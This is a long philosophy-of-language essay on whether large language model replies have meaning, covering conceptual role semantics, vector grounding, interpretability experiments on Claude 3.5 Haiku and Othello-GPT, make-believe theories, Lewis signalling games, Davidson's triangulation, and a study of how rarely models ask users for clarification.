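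Piantadosi and Hill are answering a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and begins to reply in place of one islander. The octopus has never come across a coconut and couldn't pick one out. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it lacks part of the concept, such as what coconuts look like. But they say it has other parts, just as people had a concept of water before anyone knew that water was H₂O.

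Millière and Buckner doubt that the statistical relations a model learns are the right kind of role to give its internal states content. A model might associate stamps with letters without being able to infer anything about either. But they mention evidence that models have a procedure for syllogisms that works on any subject, although stored knowledge can override it when the two conflict. Another difficulty is that if every connection contributes to a concept's role, any change in what someone believes about stamps changes what they mean by "stamp", and a model's concept would match nobody's. Defenders can say that similar roles are enough, but they would need to explain how similar the roles must be.

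### The same roles in an electrical panel

Conceptual role semantics works best for logical words. From "A" and "B" we may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" we may infer either part. On this view, anyone disposed to follow these rules means conjunction by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to grant this, and to grant that a model's text follows the rules. They object that the rules describe a pattern that many other things share, such as an AND-gate, a component in an electrical circuit:

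| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A gate that outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, computes "and" if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. If 0 stands for true and 1 for false, the same gate computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. The 1 and 0 could also be high and low voltage in a panel that represents nothing.

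Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences on either side of it express claims, and they deny that these sentences do. The objection therefore depends on their earlier argument that a model's sentences have no meaning. If the model's states for the two sentences do have content, the gate gives us no reason to think that its "and" has no meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a logical word's role may be enough to give it meaning, since logical words don't stand for things in the world. A name like "Madrid" needs something more than a role because it stands for a city.

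The problem remains even when the role is complex. A defender might point out that an electrical panel is very simple, whereas the role of "Madrid" involves Spain, Barcelona, the Prado and thousands of other things, so very few systems would have the same pattern. But suppose we train one model on English and another on English\*, the imaginary language with the same statistics and different meanings. Their states would stand in exactly the same relations, so a strict role theorist has to say that they have the same content, even though only one model learned from text about Madrid.

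Extending the roles beyond the system is more promising. Millière and Buckner explain that Ned Block's version of the theory required states to mediate between sensory inputs and behaviour. If one of the panel's states occurs when a door is open and another when a motor is running, and the panel uses them to stop the motor, we have some reason to say what the states are about. A defender who extends the roles this way must explain what connects a model's states to anything outside text.

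### What could connect a vector with a city

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the problem of explaining how a model's vector can be about something, such as a city, without somebody interpreting it that way. The problem is based on Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of characters leads only to more strings. A model seems to be in the same position, since its arithmetic leads only from vectors to other vectors.

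Their solution uses two conditions from theories of mental representation:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some causal connection with it.
2. Evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carried that information.

The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes cause. If evolution favoured the state because it helped frogs to catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it. If a state is instead about whatever causes it, this one is about flies-or-bees and is never wrong.

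A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text interacted with the world. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem instead of solving it, because they exploit content that people have already connected with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because others have told them about it. This is a good reply, but it defends something weaker than fully original content. On their account, a state can be about uranium without an interpreter, but its being about uranium may still depend on earlier speakers and writers.

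The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to favour states that track text rather than the world. The main answer appeals to training by feedback. Suppose judges compare pairs of replies and always prefer the more truthful one, and engineers adjust the weights to make such replies more probable. States that carry information about the world help produce truthful replies, so training favours them for that reason. The model may still make mistakes, as a frog does when it snaps at a bee.

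*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes this step, arguing that such training directs a model's states towards human beliefs. If all the judges thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, for example, they would reward the reply "Sydney", so a state that tracked their beliefs would do better than one that tracked the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the judges are usually right, but when belief and fact agree, the reward doesn't show which one the training selected for. The objection is weaker when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a computer tests code the model wrote.

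Grindrod thinks it would be odd for a relatively marginal stage of training to determine whether a model's states have content, because models are already impressive before this stage. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since some very simple animals have contentful states. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough to give a model's states content. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences.

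On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to have content of their own. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match images with captions. This connects one kind of vector with another, and success in training depended only on the match. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken command into steps for a robot, but engineers didn't retrain the model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot added nothing to the content of the model's states. By contrast, engineers trained RT-2, a model that controls a robot, on the robot's actions, so its training could favour states that help a robot to pick things up.

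The same reasoning applies to tools. Looking up today's weather gives a model new information, but the tool gives the model's states a new function only if training favours states that use such information well. Coelho Mollo and Millière later add that when a system combines a model with memory, search and other programs, it isn't clear which part has the content.

Their account also has the odd consequence that an accidental duplicate of a trained model, like the one Wheeler imagined, would have no contentful states, even though it gave the same replies. They accept this, and add that even a little training would begin to give the duplicate's states functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory for such cases, because it doesn't require these functions to come from biological evolution. So "intrinsic" content, in this sense, depends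 partly on the model's training, not only on what is inside the model now.

### Reading a state and changing it

To test whether a model has a particular state, researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to identify a feature of the input from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", because "keys" is plural. If a probe can identify from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations carry that information.

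A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. To find out, researchers change the activations and see what happens. If they remove the information about whether a subject is singular or plural and the model then gets its verbs wrong, it was using that information. Millière and Buckner suggest a further test for cases where the model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural" and changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject.

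Researchers have done a similar experiment with Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from transcripts alone. They could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed one square in those activations from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence that language models can develop states that track things outside language, though it expresses doubt that conceptual role semantics fits them. However, a board game has a few strict rules, unlike the world. Later work also suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent model of the board.

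Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot model. The researchers built a replacement for parts of the model from simpler units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They then traced how the features affected one another as the model produced a reply. For example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" more directly.

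The replacement only approximates the model, so the researchers checked the result by changing activations in the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Observing the Texas features could not have shown that they affected the answer, since they might have been active only because "Dallas" and "Texas" often occur together. The intervention shows that the model used an intermediate state to choose the capital, and that the rest of the computation could use a different state in its place.

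The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The researchers selected these cases, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

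The shared features are good evidence that the state for smallness isn't just about the English word "small", but it might still be about a pattern of use that the three languages share. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) raises this problem for studies that find a match between a model's states and the world. In one study, the similarities between the vectors for colour words partly matched the similarities between the colours. In another, researchers could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations. Williams warns that such matches are easy to find and show little unless the model's success depends on them. Even then, the states may match the structure of language, which in turn matches the world.

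The experiment with Texas shows that the model's success depended on its internal state, but it doesn't rule out this second possibility, because the model would answer "Sacramento" whether the features represented California or only how people use the word "California". Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define, and doesn't directly represent the world. To choose between these descriptions, we need a theory of content as well as an experiment. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the answer depends on why training favoured the features, and swapping them doesn't show why.

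### What is there before the prompt

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its activations exist only while it is processing input. Before a prompt mentions Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku has weights that would lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but no active Texas features. Ruyant says it can be intuitive to think of some weights as storing facts, though he cautions that nobody set them with that interpretation in mind. Without a prompt, then, a model may be disposed to answer "Austin" but have no current internal state that the answer would express.

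A person who is asleep still knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and a question can bring the thought to mind. The question causes her to have the thought but doesn't make it about Madrid. A prompt can work in the same way if training has already given the model's internal states their functions. Similarly, a fly triggers a state in a frog's brain that evolution has already given the function of detecting flies. The prompt would then be a cause of the reply's content without being part of what constitutes it.

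But a prompt can also determine which internal states produce a reply. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the model has to retrieve the city's name. If the user asks for a translation of "Madrid es la capital de España", the model could take the name from the prompt. Both replies could be "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but if a reply's meaning comes from the states that produced it, they might express different things.

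Some states may also get their content from the prompt itself. Any state about the cat Biscuit, for example, gets its information from the user's message. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that examples in a prompt can also give states a new function. A user might list several colour words with the numbers that screens use to display those colours, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". Coelho Mollo and Millière think that as the model infers the task from the examples, it may select activations that help it produce the right numbers. If so, the prompt supplies part of the history that gives those activations their content.

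### When a reply expresses a state

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if some of a model's states have content, a reply is meaningful in its own right when those states causally influence it. This condition is too weak to explain what the reply means. In the experiment with "small", the features that selected French influenced the answer, but the answer wasn't about French. The Texas features influenced "Austin", which is the name of a city and not of the state. Similarly, a parrot that learned to say "Good morning" whenever it saw a seed might have a state about seeds that caused the words, but the words wouldn't be about seeds.

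Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a closer connection. On their account of implicit intentions, a speaker's thought must explain why she produces her words, and her concepts must correspond to those words. The Dallas experiment provides some evidence that the model meets the first condition. Changing the model's internal state from Texas to California changed which city it named, so the reply depended on that internal state in a way that fits the state's apparent content. If the internal state really is about Texas, it is harder to deny that the model's words can depend on contentful states, as Sita's do.

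Even this connection wouldn't always give a reply its ordinary meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states might divide up the world differently from human concepts, because training is so different from a human life. Suppose the state behind "Madrid" didn't distinguish the city from its football club. If the reply meant whatever the state was about, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" wouldn't mean quite what English speakers take it to mean. But we don't treat people's words this way, since the speaker who said "rats" for "cats" still said something false about rats.

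A model's internal states and its output can also differ in content when a program chooses a token partly at random. The states might strongly favour "Madrid" as the answer to a question about Spain, and the program might still draw "Barcelona". The reply would then be a false sentence about Barcelona, even though the states were about Madrid.

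## The view that meaning arises only between user and model

Users don't see a model's internal states. They see a reply, which they read, act on and sometimes correct. On one view, this activity is the only source of a reply's meaning. The view has two versions:

- One-sided: a reply means something only because the user interprets it that way. The model supplies the characters, and the user supplies all the meaning.
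- Two-sided: a reply means something only because the user and the model have adjusted to each other until the user interprets it as the model uses it. Neither could give it that meaning alone.

An exchange adds something to what a reply says, since "Yes" makes no definite claim until we know the question. The more controversial claim is that meaning arises only between user and model, which implies that even "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing apart from the user or the exchange.

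### Meaning that the user supplies

*Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the one-sided version. John Searle had argued that a device computes only in relation to some actual or possible mind that can interpret it as computing. By the same reasoning, a language model's operations are meaningful only in relation to a mind that can interpret them as meaningful.

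This claim is too weak to be useful because it relies on merely possible interpreters. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so every reply would have every meaning. To explain why a reply means one thing rather than another, the one-sided version needs an actual interpreter, which in a chat is the user.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, such a user gives a reply ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. When the chatbot answers the question about flying mammals by mentioning a bat, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only the animal is relevant to the question, and because a claim that sports equipment is a flying mammal would be obviously false and therefore uninformative.

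When people talk to each other, the hearer uses the same clues to find out what the speaker meant. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, a model means nothing by its reply, so the user is only choosing the reading likely to bring the most knowledge. A user who took "bat" to mean the equipment would have made a bad bet, but would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood the reply. Ersatz meaning can also vary from reader to reader. If Sita came across an ant's trail that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", its meaning for her would depend on whether she happened to think of the animal or the equipment.

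But the most useful way to take a sentence isn't always what it means. Suppose a user notices that a chatbot always gives the day of a meeting one day late. When it replies "Tuesday", the user would do best to believe the meeting is on Monday. We would still say the reply was false and the user knew how to correct for it, just as someone can get the right time from a clock they know is ten minutes fast. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can agree, because on their account the user is pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the reply. Such a speaker would not use "Tuesday" for Monday, so English limits which readings the user can choose.

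### Chatbots as props

Mallory bases a theory, fictionalism about chatbots, on this kind of pretence. Mallory holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which a fictional character produces them.

The theory comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who used make-believe to explain fiction. A prop is an object that determines what the players of a game should imagine. When children pretend that the floor is lava, the floor is a prop, and a child who steps on it should imagine being burned. A prop doesn't have to be made for the game. For example, an actor can use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, even if the farmer grew it to be eaten. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that spelled out a story beginning "Once upon a time there were three bears." Someone who knew that nobody had written the story could still read and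 enjoy it.

Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone can find out where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at the arch, where Crotone really is. In the same way, a user can learn when a film starts by imagining that Siri has said it starts at eight. People can't learn this from a Ouija board, because make-believe teaches us such facts only when the prop is reliable.

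The user's question helps to set the rules of the make-believe. When someone types a sum into a calculator, the marks on its screen count as numerals. If they are looking for words that a calculator can spell upside down, the marks 0.7734 count as "hello". On Mallory's theory, the prompt therefore partly constitutes what a reply means, but only within the make-believe.

Mallory's main argument is that the alternative is worse. If replies are meaningless and people treat them as meaningful, it may seem that those people are deluded. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew this conclusion in the 1960s, when he built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Mallory points out that real beliefs bring other beliefs with them. If she had thought the program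 was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. It is more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. (Mallory accepts that some users really are deluded.)

However, a user may take "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to be a true English sentence without believing or imagining anything about who produced it. This user is neither deluded nor pretending if English words have their standing meanings wherever they appear. Mallory excludes this possibility by starting from theories on which chatbots' words are meaningless, so the argument for make-believe is only as strong as those theories.

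### How a user can misread a reply

Suppose a user asks whether to give their cat, Biscuit, paracetamol, which is poisonous to cats. The model replies "Do not give Biscuit paracetamol", but the user misses the word "not". If the reply means whatever the user takes it to mean, then it recommended paracetamol and the user understood it correctly. If the user's partner reads the same reply and notices the "not", then on this view the two don't disagree about what it means, because each has supplied their own meaning. A theory of meaning should imply that the user misread the reply.

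Defenders of pretence can say that the hurried user has made a mistake within the game, because games have rules and a competent English speaker would not use that sentence to recommend paracetamol. Props can also make something true in a game before any player notices it. In Mallory's example, it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lived near Regent's Park, because the real Baker Street is there, even if Conan Doyle never wrote so. Likewise, the word "not" is part of the prop even if the user doesn't see it.

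This is a good answer, but it is incompatible with the claim that the user supplies all the meaning. The user chose to read the reply as English, and generations of other people determined what the English sentence means, so even a pretended meaning depends mostly on the language community.

The one-sided version also threatens the meaning of what people write. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" that if one side of a communication has no meaning, the meaning the other side finds in it is an illusion. Stone and Stojnić warn that this reasoning could lead us to conclude that all meaning is "merely in the eye of the beholder". Someone reading a friend's letter, like a chatbot's user, has only marks and a knowledge of English. If the user's interpretation creates the meaning of the chatbot's reply, the reader's interpretation would seem to create the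 meaning of the letter too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the friend had intentions and the model didn't. That separates the two cases, but it does so by intentions rather than interpretation. The one-sided version then explains how people manage with text that has no meaning, and we have reason to accept it only if we already accept that meaning requires intentions.

### One lantern or two

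The two-sided version is more promising because it doesn't let either party decide alone. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how signals can get meaning from how two parties coordinate. One of his examples is Paul Revere, who rode out to warn the American colonists that British troops were coming. In a simplified version, the troops are equally likely to come by land or by sea. The sexton of a church can see them, and hangs one or two lanterns in the tower. Revere can see only the lanterns, and warns people to expect an attack by land or by sea. If the warning is right, the sexton and Revere both score 1. Otherwise, both score 0.

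The sexton follows a plan for what to hang in each case, and Revere has one for what to do when he sees each signal. The table gives the average score for the most important combinations.

| | Revere: one means land, two means sea | Revere: one means sea, two means land | Revere: always warns of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton: one for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Sexton: two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | ½ |
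| Sexton: always hangs one | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere reads them that way. Revere then gives the correct warning whether the troops come by land or by sea, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. If both reverse the code, the average is also 1. Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems.

If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of land without looking at the tower, Revere is right only when the troops come by land, so the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Neither can improve this alone, because Revere won't see any change in the sexton's signals, and if Revere starts to look, he will always see one lantern. A lantern means nothing in this combination, although the sexton hangs one every time.

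The game shows why no signal has a meaning by itself. One lantern means land in one signalling system and sea in the other, and because both systems score 1, nothing about a lantern makes it more suitable for land. One player's plan can't determine the meaning either. If the sexton hangs one lantern for land while Revere takes one lantern to mean sea, each follows a consistent code, but every warning is wrong. On the one-sided version, the lantern would mean sea because Revere interprets it that way, while on the two-sided version it doesn't yet mean either because their plans don't match.

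The philosopher Brian Skyrms and others later studied players that have no beliefs and just become more likely to repeat whatever has been rewarded. In this small game, such players reliably arrive at one of the two signalling systems. That makes it easier to imagine a language model as a player, since engineers also train models by rewarding some outputs more than others.

When a user relies on a reply, the model is in the sexton's role and the user is in Revere's. When the model acts on a prompt, the roles are reversed. Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025), in *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, describe a similar process in Charles Peirce's terms. The prompt is a sign of what the user wants, and the reply is an interpretation of it. The reply then becomes a new sign, which the user compares with what they wanted before writing another prompt. Thellefsen and colleagues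 call this a "(quasi) negotiation of meaning". The "quasi" fits their view that the model interprets prompts by matching patterns, without conscious understanding.

### Common ground

Revere needed to know only what one lantern and two lanterns stood for, but people in a conversation also rely on common ground, which is what they take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker described it as a set of possibilities that the conversation narrows down. If two people haven't settled whether Fred will come, their common ground includes both possibilities in which he comes and possibilities in which he doesn't. When one of them says that he will and the other accepts it, they discard the possibilities in which he doesn't.

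*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives an example of how the meaning of words depends on what speakers both know. Two people can see Fred and nobody else. One says "He will come", and the other understands "he" as Fred because both know who is in sight. The other replies "We will set off then", where "then" means when Fred comes, because the first remark has just made that time prominent. Each person keeps a separate record of what they have established, and both update their records in the same way. If the records come to differ, one of them has to notice and repair the misunderstanding.

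A speaker can also use a word to signal that something is already in the common ground. In Stone and Stojnić's example, "That goes back there", the word "back" is appropriate only if the speaker takes it for granted that the thing was there before. These examples support a modest two-sided view, in which the parties' shared assumptions help settle what some words contribute. They don't explain how "come" and "back" got their standing meanings.

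### Mrs Malaprop and the dog

The philosopher Donald Davidson defended the more radical view that even the literal meaning of a word can depend on the occasion. His best-known example is Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her hearers work out what she means, although no convention of English gives her words that meaning.

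Davidson distinguished two theories that a hearer has about a speaker. The prior theory is how the hearer is prepared to interpret the speaker beforehand, and the passing theory is how the hearer interprets the speaker on a given occasion. For example, a hearer may expect "epitaphs" to mean inscriptions on tombs but interpret it as meaning epithets when the speaker uses it. The speaker's passing theory is the one she intends the hearer to use, and communication succeeds when the two passing theories match. Koťátko (2025) explains in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* that Davidson took literal meaning to consist in this match between intention and interpretation. The match need not follow convention, and Davidson wrote that "convention is not a condition of language". If he was right, there is a strong case that meaning arises only between user and model.

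Davidson used triangulation to explain how words and thoughts come to be about particular things. Suppose a small child says "dog" whenever a dog runs past. The dog is one cause of the word, but so are the light that reaches the child's eyes and the activity in her optic nerves. Davidson argued that nothing about the child alone makes the word a response to the dog rather than to one of these other causes. But a parent who watches the child also sees the dog. The dog is the common cause of their responses, so it is what "dog" is about. The child, the parent and the dog form the triangle. The parent's reactions also make it possible for the child to be wrong, because the parent can object when the child calls a fox a "dog".

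In a text-only chat about Biscuit, one side of the triangle is missing, because the user can see the cat but the model receives only words about her. Mallory includes Davidson among the philosophers who have argued that machines' words don't refer to things, since machines lack the right links with the world or didn't acquire their words in the right way. A photograph would give the model some link with Biscuit, although it couldn't go and look at her again. But when a user and a model are repairing a computer program and both respond to the same error message, the model has as much access to the message as the user does, because the message is text. Davidson would still want more, because he thought triangulation was necessary for thought but not sufficient.

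Davidson's account of literal meaning has trouble with cases in which the speaker's intention and the hearer's interpretation don't match. Koťátko imagines that Pavel says to Karel "Martial wrote excellent epigrams". Pavel means exactly that, but he hopes that Karel, who doesn't know much about poetry, will think he is talking about epitaphs and amuse everyone with his answer. If the trick works, Pavel's intention doesn't match Karel's interpretation, so on Davidson's account Pavel's words should have no literal meaning. But the joke depends on Pavel having said something true about epigrams that Karel misunderstood.

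An exchange in Leighton raises the same problem for replies. A user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, and the model then describes that town's replica of the Eiffel Tower. If the first reply had no meaning until the user and model agreed on what "Paris" referred to, the user would have had nothing to correct. The user could tell that the reply was about the wrong city because it was already about the one in France.

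### Whether a model can be a party

Mutual adjustment requires two parties, and Worden argues that a model can't be one of them because it has no common ground with anybody. In his view a common ground consists of facts, and a model has only patterns of words. It learned these patterns from people who did have a common ground, so its replies look as though they came from one. Users add to the illusion because people tend to see a mind in anything that converses. But nothing holds the model to one common ground, and it may switch halfway through a reply. Worden attributes hallucinations to this because he thinks a model has no assumptions, not even the one that two people discussing history usually share, that they will stick to the truth.

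Worden argues for this view without testing it, and some of his reasons are weak. He says that strictly only digital electronics happens inside a computer, but one could equally say that only electrochemistry happens inside a brain. He also says that a language model can't finish a game of chess within the rules, but in 2023 one of OpenAI's models was finishing most of its games without breaking them. Othello-GPT's internal states tracked the pieces on a board and affected the moves it predicted, so they are hard to describe as mere patterns of words.

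Stalnaker's own account of presupposing may be easier for a model to satisfy. In a 1973 passage quoted by Stone and Stojnić, he wrote that to presuppose something is to be disposed to talk "as if" one took it for granted and expected one's listeners to realise this. Once a user has mentioned that Biscuit is a cat, a model may discuss litter trays without asking what kind of animal she is, which looks like the required disposition. Stone and Stojnić treat presupposing as one of the demanding attitudes that chatbots may lack, but on Stalnaker's "as if" wording, a model could presuppose something without having beliefs.

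Even so, the user and the model don't share context equally. Both have the transcript, so the model can adjust to what the user has already said. But two people in a room can both see that Biscuit is limping, whereas a user has to type it. Durt thinks that computing over text can compensate remarkably well for such missing context, because the patterns in human writing are closely connected to the situations people wrote in. Gvoždiak (2025) is less optimistic, and in *Pragmatics beyond humans* describes a "context frustration" in which models take in more and more text while the shared understanding of a situation breaks down. Users then have to create the conditions for communication both for the model and for themselves. If so, the user does most of the adjusting in a chat.

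Some of it could still fall to the model. Koťátko describes how a system could deal with Mrs Malaprop without having any intentions:

1. It registers that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are extremely improbable at this point in a conversation about a poem.
2. It finds words that would be probable there, and picks the ones most similar to those she used.
3. It puts "arrangement" and "epithets" into her sentence and replies to the new version.

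The system would then ask which epithet she liked best, as a considerate human listener might. A reviewer of Koťátko's article reported that in such situations OpenAI's GPT-4.5 tended to go along with what the speaker meant, while DeepSeek R1 tended to stick to the conventional meaning. This is only a reviewer's remark, but it is consistent with the idea that a model can fill the hearer's role in creating meaning. On Davidson's view, this ability wouldn't be enough to give the model's own replies meaning, because a speaker must intend something.

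Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity from norm-responsibility. A norm-sensitive system follows the norms of a practice and adjusts when someone points out a mistake. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can answer for them. Leighton thinks models are norm-sensitive, as the exchange about Paris shows, but not norm-responsible. For example, a model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia will apologise when a user corrects it, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

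That example is weaker than it seems. A person with severe amnesia may also repeat a mistake the next day, and we wouldn't conclude that they never stood by anything they said. But Leighton has other reasons, including that nobody can hold a model to account, and we can grant his conclusion for the sake of argument. It does little to weaken the two-sided version, because Revere needs the sexton's lanterns to keep matching the troops' route, and a norm-sensitive sexton would be enough for that. The missing responsibility matters more for a reply such as "I promise to keep this confidential". The user may understand the sentence, but if the model can't take responsibility for a commitment, it hasn't made a promise.

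Stone and Stojnić would say that a model doesn't have to be a party to anything, since a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. Their comparison suggests a distinction between conforming to a convention and taking part in one. According to Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that members of a population follow because they expect the others to follow it and prefer to do so as long as the others do. Chess players take part in the conventions of chess in this sense, since each relies on the other to keep to the rules. The program conforms to those conventions without expecting or preferring anything.

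Mallory reports an argument that bots can't follow conventions. According to the argument, following a convention requires being able to do otherwise, which is why driving on the left is conventional and the beating of a heart isn't. A bot can only do what its programming makes it do. But Lewis requires that the population could have settled on a different regularity. English speakers could have had another name for Madrid, whatever a model can do. The argument may show that a model doesn't take part in the convention, but the model can still conform to it.

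Conforming seems to be enough when a convention already exists. If a chess program's knight puts a human player's king in check, the player can't ignore the check just because the program has no expectations. The comparison is less helpful for new conventions, because a chess program follows rules that people have already settled. For a user and a model to give a word a new meaning together, at least one of them has to do more than conform.

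### What people settled before the prompt

Suppose somebody who has never used a chatbot asks for the capital of Spain. The user understands the reply "Madrid" at once, although the user and the model have had no chance to adjust to each other, because they already use words in matching ways. The user learned English from other people, and engineers trained the model on what English speakers had written. Without that match, the user would have to guess what "Madrid" stood for, like a rider who had never agreed on a code with the sexton. Gvoždiak describes a similar idea of Reto Gubelmann's, that a community's norms for using words leave traces in the training text, which models can learn.

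"Madrid" became a name for Madrid through coordination among many people over centuries, before the user typed anything. If a defender of the two-sided version counts that coordination as part of the exchange, then the exchange includes millions of speakers who have never met the user or the model, and the meaning no longer arises only between those two.

Davidson would reply that shared conventions give us only a prior theory, and that communication depends on the passing theory. But hearers build the passing theory out of the prior one. Mrs Malaprop's listeners understand her because they know what "arrangement" and "epithets" conventionally mean, and those meanings are what she intended to convey. Koťátko's imagined system also relies on which words English speakers would normally use there. If every word in her sentence had departed from convention as far as "epitaphs" did, neither the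 listeners nor the system could have worked out what she meant.

The exchange between user and model can settle part of what a reply in ordinary English means, though it can't be the only source of that meaning. It can select one of the meanings a word already has, as when "Paris" comes to refer to the town in Texas. It can establish who or what a name such as "Biscuit" refers to. It can also make a vague word more precise. Suppose a user asks for a short summary, rejects one of 300 words and accepts one of 150. If the model later offers "another short version", "short" means about 150 words in that exchange, though not in English generally.

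A user can even introduce a code by announcing that "green" will mean that a document is approved and "red" that it isn't. As in the lantern game, the opposite code would work just as well, but here the user alone chooses the code and the model only has to conform to it.

The best case for joint meaning is an expression that neither side has defined. For example, a model helping to repair a program with several faults might call one of them "the Tuesday problem", and the user might start using the phrase too. If both keep using it for the same fault, it becomes the name of that fault in their conversation, a use no earlier English speaker gave it. If the user has a different fault in mind, the mismatch may go unnoticed until a repair fails. But "Tuesday" and "problem" already had ordinary meanings, and the user probably relied on them to guess which fault the model was referring to.

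## Experiments on whether models and users settle meanings together

A user and a model could come to share a phrase such as "the Tuesday problem", and experiments can test whether they do. Researchers have measured how often models check what a user means, whether partners who keep referring to the same things agree on short names for them, and what happens when a prompt gives a familiar word a new meaning. If models are bad at settling meanings with users, that counts against the two-sided view, because users understand many replies from a model that hasn't adjusted to them. It doesn't count against conventional meaning, since a poor conversationalist's words can still mean what they ordinarily mean.

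### Checking what the user means

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared two sets of real chats between people and OpenAI's models with a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They had GPT-4o-mini label each turn, for instance as a clarification or a correction. In the chats with models, users clarified something in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants.

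The clarification figure compares models with users, who have a different role in the conversation. People who played the assistant also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns, which makes the figure less striking. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with a model but 3 per cent with a human assistant, which is better evidence of a problem. This comparison is still rough, because the tasks differed between the sets of conversations.

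Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 opening messages sent by real users, such as "I need to remove a heart", which might be about surgery, a photograph or a "like" on social media. The models asked a suitable question in response to about 2 per cent of the messages that called for one, and correctly asked nothing in response to 96 per cent of those that didn't. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and much of the failure seems to have come from their default behaviour. When a second program predicted that a message would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask about it, the overall score of a small Llama model rose to 54 per cent, compared with an average of 23 per cent for the unaided models.

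A model that answers the message about the heart without asking for clarification has guessed what the message means in context. If it guesses wrong and explains how to edit a photograph, its reply is useless to the user but still intelligible. The study therefore measures conversational skill and provides no evidence about whether "heart" has its standing meaning in the reply.

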